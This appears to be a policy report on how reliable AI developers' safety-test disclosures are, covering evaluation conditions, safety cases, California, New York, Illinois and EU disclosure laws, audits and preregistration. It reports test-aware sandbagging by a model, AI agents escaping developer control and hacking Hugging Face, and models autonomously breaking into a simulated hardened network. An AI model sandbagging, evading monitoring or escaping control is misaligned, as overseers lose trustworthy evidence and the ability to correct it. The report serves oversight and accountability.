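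Capability scores may also be too low if a model senses that it is being tested and holds back. Thezvi's best guess is that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, although an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the questions could also explain the conflicting results, and the evidence thezvi cites does not establish which explanation is correct.

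The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized the test, whereas an AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. But the West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring cars in ordinary use, and an AI developer can similarly compare its test results with the model's behaviour after release. That comparison comes too late to justify the release, but it can show whether to trust the developer's next set of tests.

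### Conditions of use that differ from the test

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run by the newest model cost $168. AISI had not deliberately put any weaknesses in the network, and the models did original security research to get in.

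AISI described its test conditions in unusual detail. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them, and each one affects how far the result applies to a real attack.

| Test condition | Consequence for a claim about real attacks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | A criminal using the public service would have to get past them |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms | Real defenders might stop an attack that typically takes 15 hours |
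| A setup error gave the models access to internal systems | An outside attacker would have to obtain that access first |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most companies' networks differ, and some may be easier to attack |
| The models worked without human help | A skilled attacker guiding the model might do better |

The result strongly supports the claim that these models can take over a hardened network by themselves under the stated conditions. Chance is a minor concern, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence about other networks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

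AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That fairly describes the models' ability, which better tools might increase, but it would not be a good description of an attacker's chances against a company with a security team, because several test conditions made the task easier than a real attack.

The same conditions would have strengthened a safety claim. If a model fails even with extra access and no defenders, its failure is better evidence of safety than if it had started outside a guarded network, provided that the testers gave it enough time and good tools. A developer that wants to show that a model is harmless should therefore make its tests easy for the model, and readers should be suspicious of a reassuring result from a hard test.

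Conversation tests often stop after one question, whereas real users can keep asking. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. A user who makes ten independent attempts would get at least one harmful answer about 18% of the time, and perhaps more often if the user learns from each refusal. A report could accurately state either that the model refused 98% of dangerous requests or that it gave no harmful answer in 82% of such conversations. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations, with another AI model playing the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

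### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that leads, step by step, from the evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for hazardous installations such as nuclear plants. A safety case for releasing Model M without extra safeguards might run as follows:

1. The main danger is a novice who cannot work out why an experiment failed.
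2. The 200 questions measure the help that such a person would need.
3. The testers drew out the model's best performance.
4. The model treats users as it treated the testers.
5. Users will not have better tools or more attempts than the testers had.
6. A model that scores 40% gives a novice too little help to be dangerous.

Model M's original report gave a score and a conclusion but omitted the steps connecting them. Once the developer writes down those steps, a critic can challenge a specific one. A virologist might reject the second, for example, and cite the Hong trial. The list also shows how quickly confidence falls as steps are combined. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each step and treats them as independent should be only 53% sure that all six hold. The release might still be safe for some other reason, but this argument would not be enough to show that.

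Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) works much like a safety case. In it, Anthropic argues that its protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons meet a standard in its own policy. Meeting that standard does not show that a release is safe unless the standard is strict enough, which takes a separate argument. Anthropic also removed sensitive material, including proprietary information and preliminary analyses, from the public version, so outsiders cannot examine all of the reasoning.

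A company usually writes its safety case when it already wants to release the model, and it can choose evidence that favors release. An outside reviewer therefore needs to know what the company would have accepted as evidence against release.

### Steps that a checklist can expose

STREAM asks developers to report their thresholds, the results that would change their conclusion, and disagreement. These items are useful because a developer might prefer to leave those parts of the argument out. Once a developer publishes its threshold, readers can dispute it. For example, OpenAI bases its thresholds for helping novices on experts' scores, so a model could score below them, as GPT-6 Astra did on the protocol test, and still know far more than a novice.

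OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change its view of the model's biological abilities, but it does not say which results would do so. Without stated criteria, people could use the Hong trial to argue either for relaxing the safeguards, by citing the completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6%, or for keeping them, by citing the low statistical power. A developer could avoid this dispute by committing beforehand to a rule, such as lowering its rating only if a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling found no sign of one.

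A checklist item on disagreement would require developers to publish opinions like Apollo's, as OpenAI did in GPT-6 Astra's card. Six days after the release, OpenAI also added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Readers of the card can therefore see both the claim that the model is better aligned and a serious reason to doubt some of the evidence for it.

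Readers can't use a checklist to decide how much weight a reported doubt deserves, whether an exam resembles laboratory work, whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether a missing security team matters. For instance, OpenAI is retiring two of its three tests for the most serious level of biological ability and adding three new ones. A checklist can make sure that OpenAI reports the change, but only someone who knows the biology can judge whether the new tests are better.

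AI models cannot yet be trusted to make such judgements on their own. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced TASTE, a benchmark that measures how well models judge safety research proposals. Kumari reports that the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in only 60% of cases.

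## Whether legal duties make disclosures reliable

STREAM is voluntary, so nobody can punish a developer for skipping one of its items. California and the European Union now require developers to disclose some information about advanced AI models, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A company that breaks these rules can face a fine.

Even when the law requires disclosure, readers may not get reliable information. Model M's developer could file nothing about its laboratory test, file something vague such as "the model performed below expert level", or falsely state that the test had only 200 questions. A regulator that knows who has to report can spot a missing report once the deadline passes. Recognizing a vague report takes some expertise, and exposing a false one usually requires the developer's own records.

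### Three sets of rules

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage). With each new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the results. A model card can serve as this report.

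New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The main difference is that New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The office can also make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

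The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model, although it can sometimes send an interim version first.

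| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Mainly the same companies | Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Who receives the reports | The public; the state's emergency office also gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The public; the state also gets incident reports | The AI Office |
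| What the public sees | The framework and model report, with redactions | The safety framework and model report | At most a summary |
| Who tests whether they are true | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

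Accounts of the RAISE Act differ on whether it requires independent audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit when a company first becomes large enough to qualify, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits third-party audits. MultiState is probably right, because several legal summaries call Illinois, which passed its own law in 2026, the first state to require such audits.

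### Making a false answer punishable

Supporters of liability argue that it gives companies a reason to check what they write. If no law applies, a developer loses little by wrongly reporting that a test had 200 questions. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a large developer could owe up to $1 million for that claim. A company lawyer might then ask to see the test logs before publication.

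The law excuses a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This would probably protect an honest mistake, such as the misconfiguration that led OpenAI to correct its HealthBench scores. It would give much less protection to staff who removed 60 questions after seeing the answers.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write and publish, and the state can punish those that don't. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

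However, the fines are small for companies of this size. If Model M's developer sees a one-in-ten chance that anyone will discover the missing questions, the expected fine in California is at most $100,000. That is a third of Brundage and colleagues' lowest price estimate for their most basic audit. Under the EU's rules, a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, so its expected fine at the same odds is at most $30 million. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, but a company that is caught could also face bad publicity and private lawsuits.

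The California law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every developer of a frontier model, but its clause on fines mentions only large developers, which weakens the law further.

### A reason to be vague

Critics reply that liability rewards careful wording more than careful testing. A promise to "consider all relevant evidence" is much harder to break than a promise to "delay release if the model scores above 15%." SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no minimum level of detail for any of them. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

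Court cases in other industries support this worry. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that had described its efforts to comply with regulations and then got into trouble with regulators. A US appeals court dismissed the suit because the statements were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. A lawyer who reads that decision might well advise a client to keep its statements generic. Showing that SB 53 is having this effect on AI companies would require comparing their documents from before and after January 2026.

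If a law punishes false statements but doesn't require specific ones, developers are safest being vague. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results. It encourages developers to disclose more, but doesn't require them to report how many questions a test had, how staff prompted the model, or how well people did on the same test. Model M's developer could write that it "assessed biological risk using a troubleshooting test and found performance below expert level". That sentence would be true and would probably satisfy the law, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

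The EU Code requires much more. A model report must describe how the company ran and scored its tests, how it drew out the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with people's. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must also justify accepting the remaining risk and state foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These requirements resemble several of STREAM's criteria, including some that none of the three companies met in Reed and colleagues' study.

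But the public may never see the answers, because companies have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The EU's regulator therefore gets more detail than California requires companies to publish. New York's new office might be able to combine detail with public access by writing rules about what a public report must contain.

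### An audit law that few employers seemed to follow

Under New York City's Local Law 144, companies decide for themselves whether they have to report. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers using certain automated tools to screen applicants must obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants, with fines starting at $500. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, so an employer that decides its recruiters still make the real decisions can conclude that the law does not apply.

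For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these disclosures at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, used no such tool, or used one and decided that it fell outside the definition.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and traced part of the problem to the law's wording. The law does not clearly define which tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent, so employers, software vendors and auditors largely settled these questions themselves. CDT also says the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

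The city did little to find out who was complying. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

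Two complaints in two years is weak evidence that employers obeyed the law, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Employers who didn't publish the required audit may also have failed in their duty to tell applicants about the tool.

The state AI laws avoid much of this problem because they cover only a handful of well-known companies, so anyone can see when one releases a model and check its website for a report. But SB 53 requires a new report for an existing model only after a "substantial" modification, and each developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. If Model M's developer trained it for another month on scientific papers, the developer would initially decide whether that required a new report.

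Outsiders also can't easily measure how much computing power went into a model. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The department must consider, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### The first disputes in California

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI described the framework's wording as ambiguous and read it as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including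 SB 53."

The Midas Project could make its accusation without inside information because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. This is an advantage of public disclosure over the EU's confidential reports. But the dispute depended on the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written itself, which is what critics of liability would expect.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the duty to report. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state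 senator who wrote it, called this a mistake. A company can therefore leave a serious event unreported without breaking the law. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

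The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that other statutes forbid, so the state could still rely on SB 53 in its arguments. The older laws may offer stronger remedies. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

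OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson called OpenAI's response to the attack extensive and transparent, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint instead alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has yet decided which account is right.

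If the allegations are true, an ordinary reader could not have discovered that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. The victim of the attack noticed it first, and the state then began asking for records. A false figure in a test report might never lead to a complaint from a victim.

The EU has even less of an enforcement record. The Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August 2, 2026, and a contested case would normally take much longer than the four months that have passed.

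### Who could catch a false statement

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. The law relies much more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that advocates for AI regulation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

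An attorney general who suspected a problem might find the evidence already deleted, because SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years but has no similar rule for test logs. Model M's developer could delete the record of the 60 dropped questions without breaching that requirement, at least before an investigation began.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report violations, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An older California law, which SB 53 leaves in place, still protects other employees who report illegal conduct. But a contractor or junior engineer who helped run a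 safety test may not know which rules apply, and may decide to keep quiet.

Illinois will go further than California by requiring audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent party every year to examine whether they substantially comply with the law and assess their internal controls. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the companies must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report. Illinois's ban on false statements starts a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

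TechNet, an industry group, complained that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The complaint is partly justified, because a framework that promises "appropriate" testing gives an auditor little to measure. But an auditor who asks how the company stores its test results and who can remove questions from a test might discover a weakness that readers of the report could not see. Whether an auditor would find the 60 questions depends on how closely they examine individual tests, which a check for "substantial" compliance may not require.

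The EU has the strongest powers on paper. The Commission can demand documents, question a company about them and have experts test the model. It can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. It is less clear whether that fine would apply to a false figure in a report the company submitted without such a request. The five samples from each test would not expose the dropped questions either, since the developer chooses the samples and could draw them all from the 200 questions it reported.

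The AI Act does not explicitly require audits of companies' evaluation procedures, but the Code tells companies to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). An evaluator with that access could find that Model M scores 49% on similar questions and ask why the developer reported 40%.

| Rules | Nothing filed | Something vague | Something false |
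|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Anyone can notice a missing model report, but not an unreported incident | Readers can notice it, but it may be legal | Only through a leak, a whistleblower, an accident or an investigation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | The new office could set minimum requirements | Much the same as in California, unless the office demands records |
| EU Code and AI Act | The AI Office can notice; the public usually can't | The AI Office can compare the report with a detailed list | The Commission can demand records or test the model |
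| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The auditor and the state can notice | The auditor can object, but may have no clear standard | The auditor may notice if the work includes test records |
| Local Law 144 | Rarely, because employers judge whether they are covered | Partly, because the city specifies the figures that an audit must report | Only if the auditor tests the employer's data |

So far the laws seem best at getting companies to publish something. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a new governance framework, designed to match the requirements of all three states, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. Under these laws, a company that discloses nothing risks a fine as well as the embarrassment that a voluntary transparency index can cause.

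### Federal proposals and an industry body

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do by choice. OpenAI supports the proposal. President Trump has also set up a federal scheme for frontier models by executive order, but companies need not join.

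Federal law could also weaken the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Trump has signed an order meant to discourage states from regulating AI. Companies may also challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to the legal scholar Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally seizes trade secrets and compels speech, and others could use the same arguments against future transparency laws. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a judge let the state enforce the law while the case continues, because xAI had relied on generalizations and hypotheticals.

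Existing federal law may matter more once AI companies sell shares to the public. Kahn pointed out in January that a listed company that failed to hire auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if something went wrong and its share price fell. Anthropic went public in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its investors can now sue over materially misleading statements, possibly including statements about safety, and the damages could far exceed California's $1 million. But in *Singh v. Cigna*, a shareholder suit of this kind, the generic wording protected the company.

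Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix the problems testers find. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the industry because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. An AI standards body that companies were free to leave would not have this power unless Congress granted it.

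## How to write checklist items that an auditor can test

Maryland's DNA laboratory called its results "as expected", a phrase too vague for anyone to show it was wrong. Checklist writers can prevent such answers by asking for facts in a form that someone else can check.

### What a testable item contains

Suppose a checklist item reads, "Does the report describe elicitation?" A developer could write "We used prompts designed to bring out the model's best performance" and tick "yes". An auditor could confirm only that the report contains this sentence.

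STREAM calls for more detail. In one of the sample answers McCaslin and colleagues wrote for it, a fictional developer generated five responses to each question, kept the best one and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response. An auditor with the transcripts could count the responses and measure the longest. But the answer omits where the transcripts are and how many departures from these settings would matter.

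A testable item asks for a value, the record that supports it, a procedure for checking it, a tolerance, and a statement of what the check leaves open. For Model M's elicitation, the answer might read:

> The model had one attempt at each question, with up to 8,000 tokens and no tools. The configuration file and the transcripts show these limits. An auditor can check this by opening 20 transcripts at random, all of which should follow the limits. This check does not show whether more attempts or better prompts would have raised the score.

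Naming the record commits the developer to keeping it, so an auditor can report a missing log as a finding in itself. Without the answer's last sentence, readers could take confirmed settings as proof of good elicitation.

*Evaluation Cards* covers more than 100,000 reported results, and 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

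### The STAI-X audit

The closest working example is the audit of 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. The organizers would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved any problems. For each table or figure of results, authors gave the command that produces it, the expected output and running time, and a tolerance if they did not expect an exact match. They also stated whether others could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and explained any limits.

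An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each result, inspecting the code and running what it could. Another agent reviewed the evidence and judged whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything. A person had to approve each request before the authors received it.

Dong and colleagues, who built the system, illustrate it with an invented case in which researchers declare that a script reproduces two error figures, 0.80 and 0.60, to within 0.001. The script runs without trouble but prints 0.64 and 0.36 because a square root is missing. Since the researchers committed to specific figures and a tolerance, nobody can dispute that something is wrong.

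The real audit covered 133 results. The agent failed to produce output for 85 of them, but judged that 68 of these failures required nothing from the authors, for example when a paper had disclosed that not all its data could be shared. Of the 48 results with output, three still led to a request because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper. An auditor therefore has to record separately whether a check ran, whether the result matched, and whether the developer needs to respond.

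The reviewers sent 20 requests about ten papers, mostly about missing code. Nine of the requests concerned a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and the organizers eventually closed every request. But in six cases, the agent recommended closing the request after confirming that the missing code had arrived, although nobody had fully reproduced the result. The agent also made mistakes, such as reporting a calculation as missing when it was elsewhere in the authors' files, where a human reviewer found it.

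### Whether the authors' answers steered the auditor

Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on 39 results from the ten papers that had received requests. They ran it three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones.

| Round | Results needing action, completed checklist | Results needing action, blank checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 of 39 | 28 of 39 |
| 2 | 25 of 39 | 29 of 39 |
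| 3 | 21 of 39 | 27 of 39 |
| Total | 68 of 117 (58%) | 84 of 117 (72%) |

The authors' answers steered the agent, which was probably useful in some cases, because an author who has already explained a limitation shouldn't have to explain it again. But the steering also hid at least one fault. One checklist had an instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and in all three rounds the agent followed it without rerunning the experiments. With a blank checklist, the agent once traced the numbers back to the original data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

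Authors' checklist answers could also count against them. One team had promised a script that was missing, and the agent asked for it every time it had the completed checklist. In one round with a blank checklist, the agent noticed that the script was missing but did not ask for it.

Nobody independently established which of the 39 results were faulty, so the experiment cannot show which version of the audit was more accurate. It also covered only papers already known to have problems. Still, an AI developer has more to gain than most conference authors from directing an auditor to the safest files. An auditor of Model M could guard against this by examining some of the logs before reading the developer's answers, or by giving a second team a blank checklist. This need not take long with agents, since the repeat audits with completed checklists took a median of 40 minutes per paper.

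### Five items for Model M

The items below apply the same approach to Model M. The last column gives the question that each completed item helps to answer, beyond whether the developer has reported something.

| Value the developer declares | Record | Check and tolerance | Left unchecked | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full test has 260 questions; the report covers 200, and a list explains each omission | Question file and logs of every run | Match each question in the logs to the report or the list; no gaps | Runs that nobody logged | Is the report true? |
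| Each question got one attempt, up to 8,000 tokens and no tools | Configuration file and transcripts | Open 20 random transcripts; no departures | Whether better elicitation would raise the score | Is the report true? |
| Model M answered 80 of the 200 correctly, using a named engine and grader | Stored weights, answers and marking script | Repeat the same questions; 77 to 83 correct | Whether new questions would give a similar score | Does the result recur? |
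| The tested and deployed versions have the same weights and safeguards | Hashes recorded at the test | Compute the hashes on the live servers; exact match | Changes made after the check | Is the tested system the deployed one? |
| A score above 15%, the average for novices without help, requires extra safeguards | Plan registered before the first run | Compare the plan with the report and the release decision; no unexplained change | Whether 15% is the right threshold | Does the result support the claim? |

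An honest answer to the last item would have prevented the developer from releasing Model M without extra safeguards, because 40% is well above 15%. However, an auditor can use this item to check only whether the developer followed its own rule, not whether the rule is sensible.

Some useful items, such as "Did anyone disagree with the conclusion?", cannot be given a tolerance, but an auditor can interview staff about that question. Leaving such items out because they are harder to test would make the critics' objections valid.

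### How many answers to test

An auditor may not have time to test every answer. Suppose a developer gives 28 answers, three of them false, and the auditor tests five at random. The chance that the first is true is 25 in 28. If it is, 24 of the remaining 27 are true, and so on. The chance of picking five true answers is therefore:

25/28 × 24/27 × 23/26 × 22/25 × 21/24 = 0.54

That leaves a 46% chance of catching at least one false answer. In general, if F of N answers are false and the auditor tests n of them:

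chance of catching at least one = 1 − C(N − F, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table applies the formula to 28 answers.

| Answers tested | If 1 is false | If 3 are false | If 6 are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 46% | 73% |
| 10 | 36% | 75% | 95% |
| 15 | 54% | 91% | 99.5% |

The formula assumes that testing a false answer always exposes it, but vague items cause tests to miss some false answers. If each test of a false answer exposed it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of three false answers with five tests would fall from 46% to 25%.

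The formula also assumes that the developer cannot predict the sample. The auditor should therefore draw the sample only after the developer has signed all the answers and handed over the records. Otherwise the developer could correct only the sampled answers.

An auditor who can't test every answer should always test the ones that could overturn the safety claim if false, because a random sample might miss them. For Model M, these are the answers on the number of questions, the elicitation, the deployed version and the threshold. If the auditor has time for ten tests, the other six can be a random sample of the remaining 24 answers.

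If the tests work, this plan will catch any false answer among the four important ones. But if all three false answers are among the other 24, it has a 60% chance of catching at least one, compared with 75% for a fully random sample of ten. Targeting by risk also makes sense when a whistleblower has pointed to a problem or the developer has made similar errors before. The auditor should still choose some answers at random, because a developer that knows which answers won't be checked can be careless with them.

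Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does a similar calculation for cases where a developer reports that a test found no failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests, the chance that it gives none in 299 independent requests is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Finding no harmful answers in 299 such requests is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

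The same result shows much less about rarer failures. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and it would take about 3,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5%. A checklist item should therefore require a claim like "no harmful answers in 520 requests, which makes a rate above 0.6% unlikely" instead of "no harmful answers". Even this claim holds only if the requests resemble those of real users and the model does not behave differently during tests.

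### Registering the plan before the test

Model M's last item relies on a plan registered before the test. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a procedure for AI tests similar to clinical trial registration. Evaluators set their goals, design the test and write a plan, which they file in a time-stamped repository before collecting the full data. They can keep the plan private or show it only to a trusted body, which would suit tests involving weapons. They may depart from the plan, but their final report must explain every departure.

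Model M's plan would include the questions, the threshold, the acceptable reasons for dropping a question, the number of attempts, how answers would be marked, and what the developer would do if the model exceeded the threshold.

*IatroBench* (2026), which tests what AI models leave out of clinical answers, sets out its registered plan beside what the researchers did, so readers can judge the changes. The researchers had planned to evaluate every response from the main run and exclude pilot data. Instead, 540 of the 785 scores from their structured evaluation came from a pilot, and only 245 of the main run's 3,600 responses received one. They had also planned to exclude empty answers but scored one model's empty answers. Under the registered analysis, their first hypothesis held for only five of the six models.

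A developer could still run the test privately and register the plan afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a template for researchers to report how many versions of a prompt they tried and which models they used in pilots. Honest answers reveal this experimentation, and an auditor could check all answers against the logs.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its tests before the six models it ran them on existed, so the tests could not have been chosen to fit those models' results. An AI developer cannot rely on the release date in the same way, because it has its own models long before the public does. It would have to register its plan before it had a usable version of the new model, and an auditor would need the training records to confirm the timing.

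Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't suit very short timelines or purely exploratory work. The time limit is a serious problem for tests before a release, when outside evaluators may have only a few days. But a developer that uses the same tests for each model could register most of the plan months earlier. There is also little evidence so far that the procedure helps. Five of the six worked examples apply it to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical.

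Few evaluators seem to register their plans. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch, reports that *Evaluation Cards* found its preregistration field empty for all 635 benchmarks. The pitch's author is developing a tool to fill this gap and so has an interest in the figure. *Evaluation Cards* draws mainly on published documents, so it could miss plans that evaluators filed elsewhere.

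### When the deployed system changes

Some checklist answers, such as "Model M's test had 260 questions in March", describe a past event and stay true. Other answers describe the system people are using now, and an update can make them false. Items of this second kind should include the date of the last check and list the changes that would require a new check, such as new weights, different safeguards or a different inference engine.

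The developer can then use the tolerance to decide what to do after an update. If the updated Model M gets 81 of the 200 questions right, the developer can record the new version and date. If it gets 95 right, the old capability claim no longer holds, and the developer has to reconsider the safety claim too. The developer should always compare the new result with the original one, because a series of small improvements could each fall within the tolerance but add up to a large one. The developer should also keep some questions in reserve in case the model has learned the usual ones in training.

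Auditors also need to see what changed and when. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze its plan at 14:59 on October 3, 2026, recorded the plan's hash and kept a ledger with the time of every later change. It also disclosed that three of the 13 training runs in one set were from before the freeze. A similar ledger for Model M would show whether the extra month of training came before or after the last laboratory test.

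### NIST's draft guidance

The US draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, covers some of the same topics. It groups its practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft also compares documenting criteria in advance to preregistration in science, according to the Manifund pitch.

The main difference between the NIST draft and a testable checklist item is the intended reader. NIST wrote the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, while a testable item is for someone who doubts the result and wants to check it. A developer that follows good practices should have better answers, but an outsider still needs the records to confirm that the developer followed them.

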